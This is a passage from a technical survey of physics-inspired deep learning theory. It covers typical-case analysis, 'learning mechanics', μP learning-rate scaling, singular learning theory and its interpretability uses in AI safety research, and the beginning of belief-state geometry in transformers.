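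Lipton and Steinhardt's other example comes from physics. In a well-known paper, Yann Dauphin and colleagues argued that saddle points, where the error curves up in some directions and down in others, obstruct training more than local minima do. They cited work in statistical physics for the statement that in high dimensions, nearly all local minima of certain random functions have an error close to that of the global minimum. Lipton and Steinhardt couldn't tell exactly what this meant. They believed it was partly a numerical statement, meaning that the gap in error is small for typical settings but does not necessarily vanish as the dimension grows.

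That complaint differs from the one about missing proofs. Krauth and Mézard had not proved that the capacity was 0.833, but everybody knew what the number meant, so other people could test it and eventually try to prove it. Readers can't test or prove a claim if they can't tell whether it is a limit or an observation about typical cases.

### Between the proof and the product

In 2019 Jessica Forde and the physicist Michela Paganini asked machine learning researchers to adopt more of the scientific method, using physics as their case study. They thought researchers seldom stated a hypothesis and then tested it, and seldom estimated statistical or systematic uncertainty. Repeating an experiment reduces statistical error but not systematic error, which affects every run in the same way. Some tests of KANs, for example, compared a tuned network with an untuned one, which produces a systematic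 error that extra runs will not reveal.

Forde and Paganini were mostly asking for better experiments. In *Understanding deep learning is also a job for physicists* (2020), Zdeborová also asked for a different kind of theory. She saw two groups working on deep learning. One held its theory to very high standards of mathematical rigor, and the other wanted to lower the test error and had little interest in why it fell. She compared this to a physics problem that only mathematical physicists and product engineers worked on. It would lack experimenters who want to understand nature, and theorists who explain the experiments with principled calculations that are not always fully rigorous.

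Zdeborová says that a theory of deep learning has to deal with the network's architecture, the training algorithm and the structure of the data together. Theorists can't leave out the data, because learning even simple networks is computationally prohibitive on worst-case data. Something about real data must make the problem easier, and worst-case guarantees are designed not to depend on it. This is a better argument for typical-case analysis than the usual one, that proofs are slow.

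She also concedes that the physicists' early work doesn't fill the gap. It covered networks with at most two layers and inputs without structure, and it didn't solve for the behavior of gradient-based training. These limits all apply to the perceptron calculations of the 1980s. Her comment is an appeal to physicists to join the work, so it is more about what physics could contribute than what it had contributed by 2020.

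### The case for learning mechanics

Six years later, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, argued that such a theory was emerging. They call it "learning mechanics", after classical and statistical mechanics. They want it to describe how training proceeds, and they prefer accurate predictions of averages over many weights and examples to rigorous worst-case bounds. They have a stake in the argument, since the paper largely describes their own field. Four of the fourteen authors (Simon, Atanasov, Jacot and Bordelon) were mentioned earlier for deriving the ridge regression formula.

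Their evidence comes under five headings, starting with models that people can solve exactly. Andrew Saxe and colleagues solved one in 2014, a deep network without activation functions. In the simplest version with two layers, the network has to multiply an input by s, and does so with two equal weights whose product is a. If training takes very small steps, a changes at the rate

da/dt = 2a(s − a).

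Growth is slow at first because a is small, and it is faster for larger s. If two such directions start at a = 0.001, one with s = 3 and the other with s = 1, the strong direction reaches half its final value at time 1.33, when the weak one has reached only 1.4% of its own. The weak one gets halfway at 3.45. In a one-layer model, da/dt = s − a instead, and both directions get halfway at nearly the same time. Depth therefore makes the network learn the strongest patterns first. Simon and colleagues point out that ordinary networks also often learn simpler functions before more complicated ones.

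The second heading covers limits such as infinite width. Simon and colleagues suggest that many theorists believe, without proof, that a real network is a noisy, finite approximation to an infinite one, much as a weather model on a grid approximates continuous air. They call this the Discretization Hypothesis. On this view, finite size saves money but otherwise usually does harm. They say that a general benefit of finite size would refute the hypothesis if nobody could get that benefit any other way. Suitably scaled networks of infinite width also learn features, so feature learning is not such a benefit, though it might once have looked like one.

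Empirical laws are next, and the best known are scaling laws, in which a model's test error falls as a power of its size, its data or the computing power used to train it. Another concerns sharpness, the largest curvature of the error as a function of the weights. If the error along one direction is λw²/2, where λ is the curvature, a gradient step with learning rate η multiplies w by 1 − ηλ. This shrinks w only if λ is below 2/η. For η = 0.1 the limit is 20. At a curvature of 19 each step multiplies w by −0.9, and at 21 by −1.1, which makes it over a hundred times larger after 50 steps. Jeremy Cohen, one of the fourteen, and his colleagues reported in 2021 that when networks train on the whole dataset at once, the sharpness typically rises to about 2/η and stays there. Training doesn't blow up just above that point, as it would if the error were exactly quadratic. Later calculations describe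 how the oscillations push the network back toward flatter regions.

The fourth heading is hyperparameters, the settings such as the learning rate that people choose before training. It includes the field's main practical success, described below. The last is universality, meaning that different networks often end up alike. Two image generators with different architectures produced nearly identical pictures from the same random noise. Simon and colleagues caution that how similar networks' internal representations appear depends on how one measures similarity.

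The evidence under these headings isn't equally strong. Exact solutions and limits are pieces of theory, while scaling laws and universality are mostly regularities that a theory would have to explain. Simon and colleagues say that no framework can yet reliably predict scaling-law exponents in realistic settings. Such regularities can be good evidence that a theory can be found, as Kepler's laws were for gravity, but they are not themselves a theory.

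### Answers to the sceptics

Simon and colleagues also answer the objection that decades of effort have produced no theory. They reply that deep learning's success is recent, that there is much more to measure than before, and that sciences usually take decades to mature. They admit that a full theory of large language models is far off, but expect "local theories" of separate parts to be useful sooner. If the important structure turns out to be in the data, they want a theory of data as well.

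Another objection is that AI will understand itself before people do. They think it more likely that experts will work alongside AI for a while, and that people who oversee AI systems will need a theory they can read. Shmalo's work with AI systems on the perceptron fits the first prediction, but it's only one case, and people had already formulated the problem precisely.

They warn newcomers that conferences tend to "reward technical complexity and undervalue simplicity". Lipton's story about adding equations supports this. The published reviews of the committee-machine paper are more mixed, since one reviewer found its rigorous sections too technical. If the warning is right, a physicist's short heuristic argument may look too easy to reviewers who value difficulty, and a long one may still look unfinished to reviewers who want a proof.

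### The experiment with random labels

In April 2026 LawrenceC, who writes about AI safety on the forum LessWrong, published *The paper that killed deep learning theory*, which explained why so many people had given up on theory. The title refers to a 2016 paper by Chiyuan Zhang and four co-authors, including Recht. They trained standard image classifiers on photographs with random labels, so that a picture of a dog might have the label "truck". The networks memorized the labels almost perfectly. On the smaller of two datasets, this took only 1.5 to 3.5 times as long as learning the true labels. On the much larger one, ImageNet, one network matched 95.2% of the random training labels.

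The result is a problem for any bound that depends only on the type of network, the training method and the number of examples. With ten classes and random labels, a network makes no training errors but gets 90% of new examples wrong, so a valid bound must be at least 90%. Using correct labels changes none of the things the bound depends on, so it is still at least 90% even for a network that predicts well.

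Zhang and colleagues added a short proof that a two-layer ReLU network with 2n + d weights can fit any labels on n points in d dimensions. The network uses d weights to project the points onto a line, n more to place a kink between each pair of neighbors, and the last n to set the outputs one at a time. For 50,000 small color images of 3,072 numbers each, this comes to about 103,000 weights, and networks used in practice had millions.

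This experiment does not refute physicists' typical-case formulas, because they depend on what the student has to learn. In the earlier ridge regression example, the predicted test error was about 0.0001 for a target in the strong directions. If the labels are instead pure noise of variance 1, the same student still fits all its examples exactly, but the formula predicts an error of 1.22, worse than always guessing zero. The experiment also does not refute some newer guarantees, such as the compression-based ones Wilson favors, because they depend on the trained model. LawrenceC agrees that the title is exaggerated and that the 2016 paper did not address every theoretical approach.

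In the comments, a reader who defended theory compared it to physics before the Second World War. A physicist who wanted to know whether the sun would destroy the earth had only idealized models, limits and the hydrogen atom. Each explained a tiny part of the sun's behavior, but physicists were right to keep working on them. LawrenceC replied that physicists of the time already knew much more than that. They had identified hydrogen and helium in the sun from its light. They also knew that four hydrogen nuclei weigh about 0.7% more than one helium nucleus, which pointed to the source of the sun's energy. Deep learning has statistical regularities such as the scaling laws, but only rudimentary ideas about what networks are made of or what drives them.

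LawrenceC wants more investment in theory, but complains that learning mechanics has "dropped the level of ambition so much as to be uninteresting". On this view, a new theory should either offer an insight as distinctive as those of relativity or quantum mechanics, or be supported by interesting experiments. The standard for insight seems too high, since most useful physics doesn't meet it. The request for experiments is fair, and Rahimi makes it too.

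### Does learning mechanics do anything useful?

LawrenceC had reviewed the paper by Simon and colleagues a few days earlier in *Quick Paper Review*, and found its argument that there will be some theory stronger than its argument that the theory will be broad or useful. LawrenceC wrote that most work in learning mechanics leads only to more learning mechanics and explains facts that people already knew. One notable exception, according to the review, is the rules for adjusting hyperparameters as a model grows, though people could have found these by trial or with a toy model. Engineers who train large language models had told LawrenceC that the academic theories were no use to them. This evidence is secondhand and the number of engineers is unstated, but they are the people best placed to know.

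One commenter concluded from the same facts that if a sophisticated theory of the learning process can't explain the best models, the important complexity is probably in the data. LawrenceC answered that the random-label experiment had already shown that the data matter, and asked why anyone should expect a theory of data to do better. Zdeborová's three ingredients suggest that neither a theory of the learning process nor a theory of data will be enough alone, because engineers choose architectures to suit the data.

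The reviewer, LawrenceC, softened these views within days, after reading more of the older work on infinitely wide networks. That work was a tradition built up over several years, not the achievement of one brilliant person, as LawrenceC had remembered it. It had also made predictions that experiments later confirmed.

### Benchmarks and shared code as rigor

The word "alchemy" also unfairly suggests that the field lacks discipline. Alchemists guarded their recipes, while machine learning researchers often publish their code and data, so that anyone with enough computing power can check a result. Nguyen says that AI research, done properly, compares well with other sciences in this respect. He treats testing against benchmarks as a form of rigor that takes the place of understanding. Deep learning researchers have to rely mostly on tests because theory rules out very little, whereas aeronautical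 engineers test aircraft whose behavior theory already constrains.

He also notes that nobody calls medicine alchemy, although doctors use drugs whose mechanisms they only partly understand. He thinks the difference is that a doctor can usually say whether a question is about molecules, cells or organs. With a neural network, it is often unclear whether to look for the cause of a behavior in single units, the interaction of layers, training or the data.

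Benchmarks show that one system beat another, but most papers claim more than that. Lipton and Steinhardt describe a 2018 study by Gábor Melis, Chris Dyer and Phil Blunsom of language models whose inventors had credited their progress to new architectures. When Melis and his co-authors tuned the hyperparameters of every model with equal care, a standard design that had hardly changed since 1997 performed best. The inventors had reported real scores but explained them wrongly. Nguyen similarly distinguishes getting the same numbers again from reaching the same conclusion under different conditions, which is much harder. Shared code and benchmarks answer the charge that the field is undisciplined, but they don't provide the explanations Rahimi asked for.

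### One practice that theory changed

The learning rate is the clearest case in which theory changed what engineers do. Training takes too long if the rate is too small and fails if it is too large. The best value used to change with the size of the model, and trying many values on a large model is extremely expensive.

A rough calculation shows how the learning rate should change with width. A unit in a hidden layer of width n multiplies n signals, each of size about 1, by n weights and adds the results. The initial weights are random and about 1/√n in size, so most of the terms cancel and the total is about 1. Adam then changes every weight by roughly the learning rate η, whatever the size of the gradient. These changes tend to line up with the signals, so their effects add up instead of canceling, and one step changes the total by about nη.

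| Width | Learning rate | Change in the unit's total per step |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 256 | 0.001 | 0.26 |
| 4,096 | 0.001 | 4.1 |
| 4,096 | 0.001/16 | 0.26 |

The learning rate for these layers should therefore fall as 1/n. Weights that read the raw input can keep the same rate, since the number of inputs does not grow with the width. An engineer can tune a small model, which takes little compute, and use the rescaled values for a large one. The full set of rules is called the maximal update parameterization, or μP. In 2022 Greg Yang and colleagues used it to tune a model with 6.7 billion parameters by experimenting on one with 40 million. They reported better results than those published for a GPT-3 model of the same size, and the tuning used 7% as much compute as the training. The chip company Cerebras used μP for language models that it released in 2023.

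Physics contributed to μP through earlier work at Google, where a group that included physicists studied how signals pass through random networks. Yang's mathematics grew out of that work. The theory preceded the demonstration on large models, so μP passes the test set in the first section for Zdeborová's claim.

LawrenceC is right that a toy model gives the same rule, as the calculation above shows. But a short heuristic calculation with a stated limit, confirmed by experiment, is what physicists mean by theory. The heavier mathematics added a classification. According to Simon and colleagues, every way of scaling a network with its width that neither makes training diverge nor prevents learning leads either to features that stay fixed during training or to features that change. The theory still doesn't explain why the rule works so well at ordinary widths, because it strictly applies only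 as the width goes to infinity. Later work suggests that the few quantities that determine the best learning rate stabilize quickly as a network gets wider.

### One practice that needed no theory

The calculation takes Adam for granted, but nobody has a good explanation for Adam's success. Simon and colleagues list as an open question why Adam and similar methods consistently beat plain gradient descent at training large language models. People chose Adam because it worked, and kept using it after Reddi and his co-authors found the error in its convergence proof. This is the pattern LeCun described, in which the engineering comes first, and waiting for a correct theorem would have delayed the field by years. But Simon and colleagues point out that without an explanation, nobody can predict when such a method will fail or say how to design a better one.

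## Singular learning theory in AI safety

The dispute over singular learning theory (SLT) is about whether its theorems explain how real networks learn. Their proofs are sound, unlike that of the convergence theorem published with the Adam optimizer. Sumio Watanabe of the Tokyo Institute of Technology developed the theory from the late 1990s, and a group of AI safety researchers took it up in the early 2020s. SLT originated in mathematics, but its central quantity, the free energy, comes from statistical physics.

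### The free energy formula

SLT is about Bayesian learning, in which a learner spreads probability over all possible weights instead of choosing one set. It starts with a distribution called the prior, then shifts probability toward weights that predict the data well, which produces the posterior. The free energy is minus the logarithm of the probability that the learner assigned to the whole dataset before seeing it, so a low free energy means that the learner's predictions, averaged over the prior, matched the data well.

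Watanabe proved that for a large number of examples n, the free energy is approximately

nL + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n,

with an error that stays bounded as n grows. L is the loss per example of the best weights, and the other terms are the price of not knowing those weights in advance. λ is the learning coefficient, and m, a whole number called the multiplicity, makes a smaller correction. The older formula, which statisticians use to compare models, has (d/2) log n in place of both terms, where d is the number of parameters. There each parameter costs half a log n, whether or not it does anything.

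The price comes from a volume. Let K be the amount by which some weights predict worse, per example, than the best ones. After n examples the posterior discounts those weights by a factor of about e^(−nK), so it mainly keeps weights with K below 1/n. Watanabe showed that the share of the prior with K below a small ε is roughly

c · ε^λ · (log(1/ε))^(m−1)

for some constant c. Setting ε = 1/n and taking minus the logarithm gives the last two terms of the free energy, plus a constant.

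The older formula assumes that only one setting of the weights is best and that the loss curves upward from it in every direction. Neural networks break both conditions, so statisticians call them singular. For example, if a unit's outgoing weights are all zero, its incoming weights can take any value without changing the output.

Two models, each with two weights between −1 and 1, show the difference. In the first, K = w₁² + w₂², so only w₁ = w₂ = 0 is optimal, and the region where K is below ε is a disc of area πε. In the second, K = w₁²w₂², so the weights are optimal whenever either of them is zero, and the region where K is below ε is a cross along the two axes, with area 2√ε · (2 + log(1/ε)). *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026) uses the second model to introduce the theory to mathematicians.

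| | K = w₁² + w₂² | K = w₁²w₂² |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Learning coefficient λ | 1 | 1/2 |
| Multiplicity m | 1 | 2 |
| Share of all weights with K below 0.001 | 0.08% | 14% |
| Complexity terms at n = 1,000 | 6.9 | 3.45 − 1.93 ≈ 1.5 |

One ordinary parameter carries a penalty of 3.45 at this sample size, so the second model's penalty for two parameters is smaller than an ordinary model's penalty for one.

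When the region is too complicated to draw, Watanabe (2006), in *Singularities in Learning Theory*, finds λ and m using a zeta function, the integral of K^z over the weights. For the cross, the integral equals 4/(2z + 1)², which becomes infinite at z = −1/2, so λ = 1/2. The exponent 2 gives m = 2. For the disc, the integral equals π/(z + 1), which becomes infinite at z = −1, so λ = 1 and m = 1. Levine notes that calculating λ exactly this way is feasible only for small models.

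The same coefficient determines how well a Bayesian student predicts. Its average error on new examples, beyond the unavoidable part, is about λ/n.

The formula also applies separately to different regions of the weights, each with its own L and λ. Suppose one region contains a crude solution with λ = 10, and another contains an accurate one with λ = 30 and a loss lower by 0.01 per example. For the accurate solution, the nL term is smaller by 0.01n and the λ log n term is larger by 20 log n. The posterior favors the crude solution up to about 20,000 examples and the accurate one beyond that. Physicists call a switch like this a phase transition.

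### Why safety researchers took it up

Two networks can have the same training loss but use different algorithms, and then behave differently on inputs unlike their training data. Ordinary testing can miss this. If a network's internal structure forms in distinct transitions, and a single number changes at each one, researchers could track that number during training and examine the network whenever it changed, without knowing in advance what kind of structure to look for.

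In the AXRP podcast episode *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet* (2024), Murfet, a mathematician, said that his group had spent three or four years exploring how SLT applies to deep learning and, more recently, to alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend. In 2023 he and Jesse Hoogland, who trained in physics, were among those who proposed "developmental interpretability", the study of how structure forms as a network trains. Mechanistic interpretability more often analyzes the parts of a finished network. Hoogland co-founded the nonprofit Timaeus that year to pursue the idea of developmental interpretability.

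The group also hoped to connect a network's structure to its training data, since developers influence a model largely by choosing that data. In the 2025 position paper *You Are What You Eat*, Simon Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland, Murfet and colleagues argued that alignment depends on understanding how patterns in the data produce structure in the model.

### Skalse's polynomial

Some early publicity promised more than this. A 2023 forum post, "Neural networks generalize because of this one weird trick", treated complex singularities, fewer parameters, simpler functions and better generalization as equivalent.

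Joar Skalse, an AI safety researcher who had attended a workshop on SLT that June, objected in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*. He accepted the theorems but argued that they do not explain why training finds functions that predict new data well. A network with 500,000 parameters can learn from 50,000 images of digits and classify new ones accurately, even though it could also have fitted random labels. He denied that a low λ implies a simple function.

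His example was a learning machine with 15 weights:

f(x) = θ₁ + θ₂θ₃x + θ₄θ₅θ₆x² + θ₇θ₈θ₉θ₁₀x³ + θ₁₁θ₁₂θ₁₃θ₁₄θ₁₅x⁴.

The only data point is x = 1, y = 1. Both f(x) = 1 and f(x) = x⁴ fit it, and the constant is the more sensible guess. Skalse thought x⁴ had the lower λ, because the weights can move in more directions without changing that function.

Murfet replied that he wasn't sure which function had the lower learning coefficient, λ, and a direct calculation suggests that the example fails. If there are enough data to fix all five coefficients of the polynomial, each adds 1/2 to λ whether it is zero or not, so every function the machine can learn has λ = 5/2. The multiplicity, m, breaks the tie. A polynomial coefficient that is a product of j weights adds j − 1 to m if it is zero and nothing otherwise. That gives m = 11 for the constant and 7 for x⁴, so SLT slightly favors the constant.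 With only the single data point, λ is 1/2 for every exact fit.

The argument works for a different example, f(x) = a² + (1 − a²)x⁴, which has one weight and fits the data point for every a. The function is x⁴ at a = 0 and the constant 1 at a = ±1. a² is within 0.01 of its value for x⁴ when a is between −0.1 and 0.1, a range of length 0.2. It is that close to its value for the constant only when a is in one of two ranges with a total length of about 0.02. A student with a uniform prior is about ten times as likely to end up near x⁴ as near the constant. The learning coefficient is 1/4 for x⁴ and 1/2 for the constant.

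Watanabe's theorems apply to this hypothetical machine as much as to a neural network, so they can't by themselves explain why neural networks do better than it would.

Skalse's own explanation was that far more settings of a neural network's weights produce simple functions than complicated ones, and that training roughly samples from the settings that fit the data. He used "simple" to mean, more or less, that a short computer program can compute the function. He had worked on the research behind this explanation, so he was also defending a rival theory.

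### Murfet's reply

Murfet's answer separated two puzzles that people often treat as one. The general puzzle is how a model with far too many parameters can predict well, when the older formula penalizes every parameter. Murfet thought SLT came close to solving it, if the large-n limit is a fair approximation and results about Bayesian learners carry over to gradient descent. The specific puzzle is why neural networks in particular predict well on the data people care about. Murfet said SLT gave no deep reason for this, because an answer would need some fact specific to neural networks, and the existing results covered only a few simple kinds of network. Skalse replied that he could not have described his own criticism better.

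They also agreed that λ depends on the model as well as the function. It measures how easily a given model's weights can be refined once they are nearly right, which may be easy in one architecture and hard in another, even for the same function.

Murfet conceded part of the complaint about publicity. He had met people in Berkeley and elsewhere who believed SLT had solved the specific puzzle, and he accepted that the posts did too little to prevent this impression. Where the posts misled people, he wrote, they did "a disservice to the ongoing scientific work". Liam Carroll, who had written one of them, answered that almost nobody knew about SLT at the time and that an introduction had to attract attention before adding caveats. Murfet now saw the theory's value in helping to understand phase transitions and emerging structure, and Skalse agreed that it might help there.

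The most common objection to singular learning theory is that real networks aren't Bayesian learners. Skalse, though a critic of the theory, considered gradient descent close enough to Bayesian sampling in practice, while Murfet, who defends it, thought the gap was probably wider. Levine calls it a central open question whether the geometry that governs Bayesian learners also predicts what gradient descent finds.

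Patrick Forré, a professor at the University of Amsterdam, thought Skalse had misdescribed the theory. Skalse had written that SLT ignores both the prior and the way weights produce functions, but Forré correctly pointed out that λ is calculated from these two things and the true distribution. Still, replacing one smooth prior with another leaves λ unchanged as long as neither rules out any weights, and Skalse's argument needs only that the theorems hold for good and bad models alike. Forré also found λ/n a very satisfying result, comparable to what worst-case theory offers but about the average case. He suggested renaming the post to say that deep learning researchers are interested in something SLT doesn't currently provide, which neither side would have much reason to dispute.

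One commenter sketched how a fact about neural networks might fill the gap. Suppose that a network with three hidden units generated the data and the network being trained has four. There are several ways to switch off the spare unit, each of which leaves some weights free to vary, so λ is lower than if all four units were necessary. Data from a small network are therefore easier to learn. But, as Skalse replied, this explains success on real data only if small networks resemble whatever generates those data.

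### Measuring the coefficient

The hope of watching a network's structure form requires an estimate of λ for a real network. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (2023), by Edmund Lau, Murfet and three co-authors, defines the coefficient for the neighborhood of one trained network and estimates it by sampling. Starting from the trained weights, a program takes many small steps that combine gradient descent with random noise, while a pull toward the starting point keeps it from wandering off. The estimate is

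(n / log n) · (average loss along the way − loss at the start).

With a million examples, if random steps raise the loss by 0.001 on average, the estimated local learning coefficient is about 72. The steps raise the loss only in directions where it is steep, so directions that don't affect the loss add nothing to the estimate. For an ordinary valley with d steep directions, the coefficient is d/2.

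Rescaling two neighboring layers in opposite directions changes the size of a weight matrix's eigenvalues but not the network's output or its learning coefficient. *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (2024) confirmed that estimates of the coefficient also stay the same, and found them accurate on deep linear networks with up to 100 million parameters, where a theorem gives the true value. Nobody knows the true value for a language model, so researchers have to treat the estimate as an indicator and look for independent evidence that it is meaningful.

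Hoogland, Murfet and colleagues looked for such evidence in a two-layer language model with about three million parameters. They tracked the estimate over 50,000 training steps, divided training into five stages at the points where the curve leveled off, and checked what had changed in each stage. The model first learned which token (a word or piece of a word) tends to follow which, and then learned longer phrases. Later it formed induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came after it. The estimate mostly rose during training but dipped slightly in the third stage, when the first parts of the induction mechanism appeared.

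This match is encouraging, but the researchers made it in hindsight, and earlier work had already shown that induction heads form in such models. It doesn't show whether a change in the estimate would lead anyone to a structure they weren't looking for.

In a follow-up study, George Wang, Hoogland, Murfet and two co-authors varied the weights of one attention head at a time. An attention head is a part of a language model that lets one position in the text draw on others. The resulting curves distinguished the induction heads from heads that memorize common phrases.

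### Are singularities responsible?

The mathematician Dmitry Vaintrob had already published measurements of this kind when he wrote *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*. He complained that researchers measure interesting physical quantities in networks and then wrongly assume that singularities explain them. For instance, the estimate of λ is what a physicist would call a heat capacity, which describes how a system's energy responds to temperature, and any system has one whether or not it is singular.

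Watanabe's theorems hold the number of parameters fixed while the data grow without limit. In a network with a great many parameters, Vaintrob pointed out, the amount of data needed to guarantee that the formula is accurate can be exponentially large. The theorems also need the singularity to be exact. If we add a tiny term to the cross from the first example, so that

K = w₁²w₂² + 0.000001 · (w₁² + w₂²),

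then only the origin is optimal and the true coefficient jumps from 1/2 to 1. With a thousand examples the extra term makes no noticeable difference, and the student behaves as before. The theorem's answer becomes accurate only with far more than a million examples. Real networks are full of small imperfections like this one, so an estimate at a realistic sample size can be informative without being an estimate of Watanabe's λ.

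Vaintrob gave two cases in which he thought predictions from SLT fail. One is a network that learns modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face. Such networks show grokking, in which they first memorize the training examples and only much later start to answer new ones correctly. According to Vaintrob, the experiments match a mean-field calculation, in which each unit responds to the average of the others and behaves, to a first approximation, like an independent draw from one fixed distribution. The leading term of the free energy comes from an integral over that distribution, and its coefficient is irrational, whereas λ must be a ratio of whole numbers.

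The other case is approximating a large weight matrix as a product of two smaller ones, which engineers do to adapt language models with little compute. SLT gives an interesting answer if some of the matrix's singular values are exactly zero and the rest are clearly larger. In real models, Vaintrob says, the singular values shrink gradually, roughly as 1/i^0.3 to 1/i^0.5. With an exponent of 0.4, the tenth is 40% of the first, the hundredth 16% and the thousandth 6%, so there is no natural cutoff between large and small values. He reports that setting the small ones to zero gives the wrong growth rate for the free energy.

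The modular addition case is better supported than the matrix case because it rests on a published theory that experiments had confirmed. Vaintrob left out much of the mathematics for the matrix case and promised a fuller account. On the other side, Murfet had told Skalse that the usefulness of the large-n formula was an empirical matter, and that the formula had worked surprisingly well at modest n in a toy network. Vaintrob admired the experiments and wanted them to continue. He only wanted people to describe them in the language of physics, as measurements of free energy and heat capacity, rather than as confirmations of SLT.

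### From 14 million to 9 billion parameters

Much of the later work uses susceptibilities, another idea from physics. Physicists measure a magnet's susceptibility by applying a weak magnetic field and recording how much the magnetization changes. In a network, researchers instead ask how one component, such as an attention head, would respond if one token of the training text counted slightly more toward the overall loss. They don't need to retrain the network to find out, because they can calculate the response from the covariance between the loss on that token and the overall loss as the sampler varies the component's weights.

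*Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) used susceptibilities to sort tokens by how the components of Pythia-14M, an open language model with 14 million parameters, respond to them. It found 510 clusters, including grammatical patterns and pieces of computer code. About half matched features that researchers had found separately with sparse autoencoders, a standard tool of mechanistic interpretability. This agreement is better evidence than the stages in the small model, because the two methods have little in common.

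*Patterning* (2026) reverses the calculation, starting with the desired structure and working out how to change the data to produce it. By giving some training text more weight, the researchers sped up or delayed the formation of induction heads in a small language model. They also trained networks to recognize balanced brackets, a task that several algorithms can solve perfectly on the training data, and steered them toward one algorithm by targeting its λ. Of the experiments, this one comes closest to the original safety goal, because the choice of algorithm affects what a network does on unfamiliar inputs, but it is still far from shaping a model's intentions.

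*Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) tests a different consequence of the theory. An ordinary model trained on n examples needs to store each parameter only to a precision of about 1/√n, which takes ½ log n units of information per parameter. A singular model needs only λ log n in total, so a network with a low λ should be easy to compress. In Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters, estimates of λ were closely related to how well the networks survived compression. Researchers have since applied related methods to a reward model (a network that scores another model's answers) with 9 billion parameters.

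The most demanding comparison came from outside the founding group. In *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) first used interventions to find which of Pythia-1B's 144 components, including attention heads, help it match brackets. They then measured the geometry of the loss for every component at all 154 saved points in its training, so they could compare the geometry with a mechanism they had established without it.

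Ji and colleagues also found a serious problem with the usual sampler. In a model this large, it moves each weight by several times the weight's own size. This changes the model's predictions, so the estimate no longer describes the region around the trained network. Pulling the weights back toward their trained values strongly enough to prevent this makes the estimate depend only on the prior. The researchers instead accepted only steps that preserved the predictions.

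They showed, too, how much of an estimate ordinary curvature can account for. If the loss is a simple bowl, each direction adds

½ · s/(1 + s),

where s is the curvature in that direction multiplied by two settings of the sampler. A direction with s = 100 adds 0.495, one with s = 1 adds 0.25 and one with s = 0.01 adds 0.005. The estimate is a soft count of steep directions, and changing the settings changes the count.

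When a component's effect on the bracket task changed between neighboring points in training, its average curvature tended to change too. The median rank correlation was 0.51, but much of it reflected a trend shared by the whole model. The count of steep directions was more specific to individual components, but it did not track the growth of a component already in the mechanism, and a monitor would need to track this. Pythia-1B was also only moderately good at the task. It predicted the right closing bracket 59.5% of the time, though most of its errors were opening brackets, which were often legal continuations.

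Geometry and mechanism therefore seem to be related in a model of realistic size. But average curvature is a standard statistical quantity that can be calculated without SLT, so the strongest correlation supports Vaintrob's reading of the experiments more than it supports the theory of singularities.

### Peer review and uptake

Machine learning reviewers have accepted this work. Lau and colleagues' paper on the local learning coefficient appeared at the 2025 International Conference on Artificial Intelligence and Statistics, about two years after they first posted it. Also in 2025, ICLR accepted the study of single attention heads and TMLR published the paper on stages. Skalse and Vaintrob both raised their objections on forums, and neither objected to a missing proof.

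In their exchange, Skalse and Murfet agreed that SLT was fairly obscure in academia, though popular among AI safety researchers. By 2026 it had spread somewhat. Levine's survey features it prominently and lists the link between Bayesian learning and gradient descent as an open problem. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability for AI safety, covers the local learning coefficient in an appendix. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) applies SLT to grokking. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) gives an upper bound on the coefficient at singular points, because an existing formula for the well-behaved points sometimes gives a result far from the known value.

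This uptake is real but limited. The surveys describe the coefficient without using it, and Ji and colleagues had to change the sampler before they could use it. Most of the experiments on language models still come from Timaeus and its collaborators. Friction between research cultures doesn't explain this very well, since the papers passed review and the theorems meet the strictest standard of proof. Practical obstacles seem more important. Estimates depend on settings that are hard to choose, and the theory's guarantees don't cover gradient descent. None of the experiments described here detected a dangerous capability as it formed, so a developer who already tests each saved version of a model has little reason to add a sampler that needs a lot of compute.

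SLT also has no heading of its own among the five lines of evidence for learning mechanics that Simon and colleagues set out in 2026. They want a theory of the path gradient descent takes, whereas SLT describes where a Bayesian student's probability concentrates. The information-theoretic approach, which treats learning as compression, is the closest to SLT of the neighboring approaches they discuss. They expect some version of this view to hold, but think someone still has to show how a network's architecture and training produce the compression. For SLT, that means answering the question about neural networks that Murfet left open in 2023.

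## Belief-state geometry and renormalization in interpretability research

Singular learning theory studies the geometry of a network's weights. Two other physics-style AI safety programs study how a network represents its data. The first applies computational mechanics, a theory physicists developed to study the limits of prediction in chaotic systems. In 2024 the theory predicted a specific shape inside small transformers, and researchers have since looked for similar shapes in larger models. The second would adapt renormalization to interpretability, but it is still mostly a proposal.

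### What a predictor has to remember

A hidden Markov process is a machine with a few internal states. At each step it emits a token and moves to another state, with fixed probabilities. An observer sees only the tokens. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) introduces the idea with a machine that cycles through three states. It emits a 0 from the first, a 1 from the second and a random bit (R) from the third, so its output looks like 01R01R.

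The observer's belief state is the list of probabilities for where the machine is now. If η is that list written as a row, then after a token x the new belief is

η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾**1**).

The entry of T⁽ˣ⁾ in row i and column j is the probability that a machine in state i emits x and moves to state j. The symbol **1** is a column of ones, and dividing by the total makes the probabilities add up to 1 again. This is Bayes' rule, and statisticians have used the same calculation for decades.

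| Tokens seen so far | Next is the fixed 0 | Next is the fixed 1 | Next is the random bit | Chance that the next token is 0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 1, 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |

After both "1, 0" and "0, 1", the next token is equally likely to be 0 or 1, but the beliefs differ. If a 0 comes next, the token after it is certain to be 1 in the first case and 0 in the second. An observer who remembered only the odds for the next token would lose information needed to predict the one after it.

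Three probabilities that add up to 1 mark a point in a triangle. With more than three states, the point lies in a simplex, the triangle's counterpart in higher dimensions. The points an observer's beliefs can reach form the belief-state geometry, which is a fractal for some processes.

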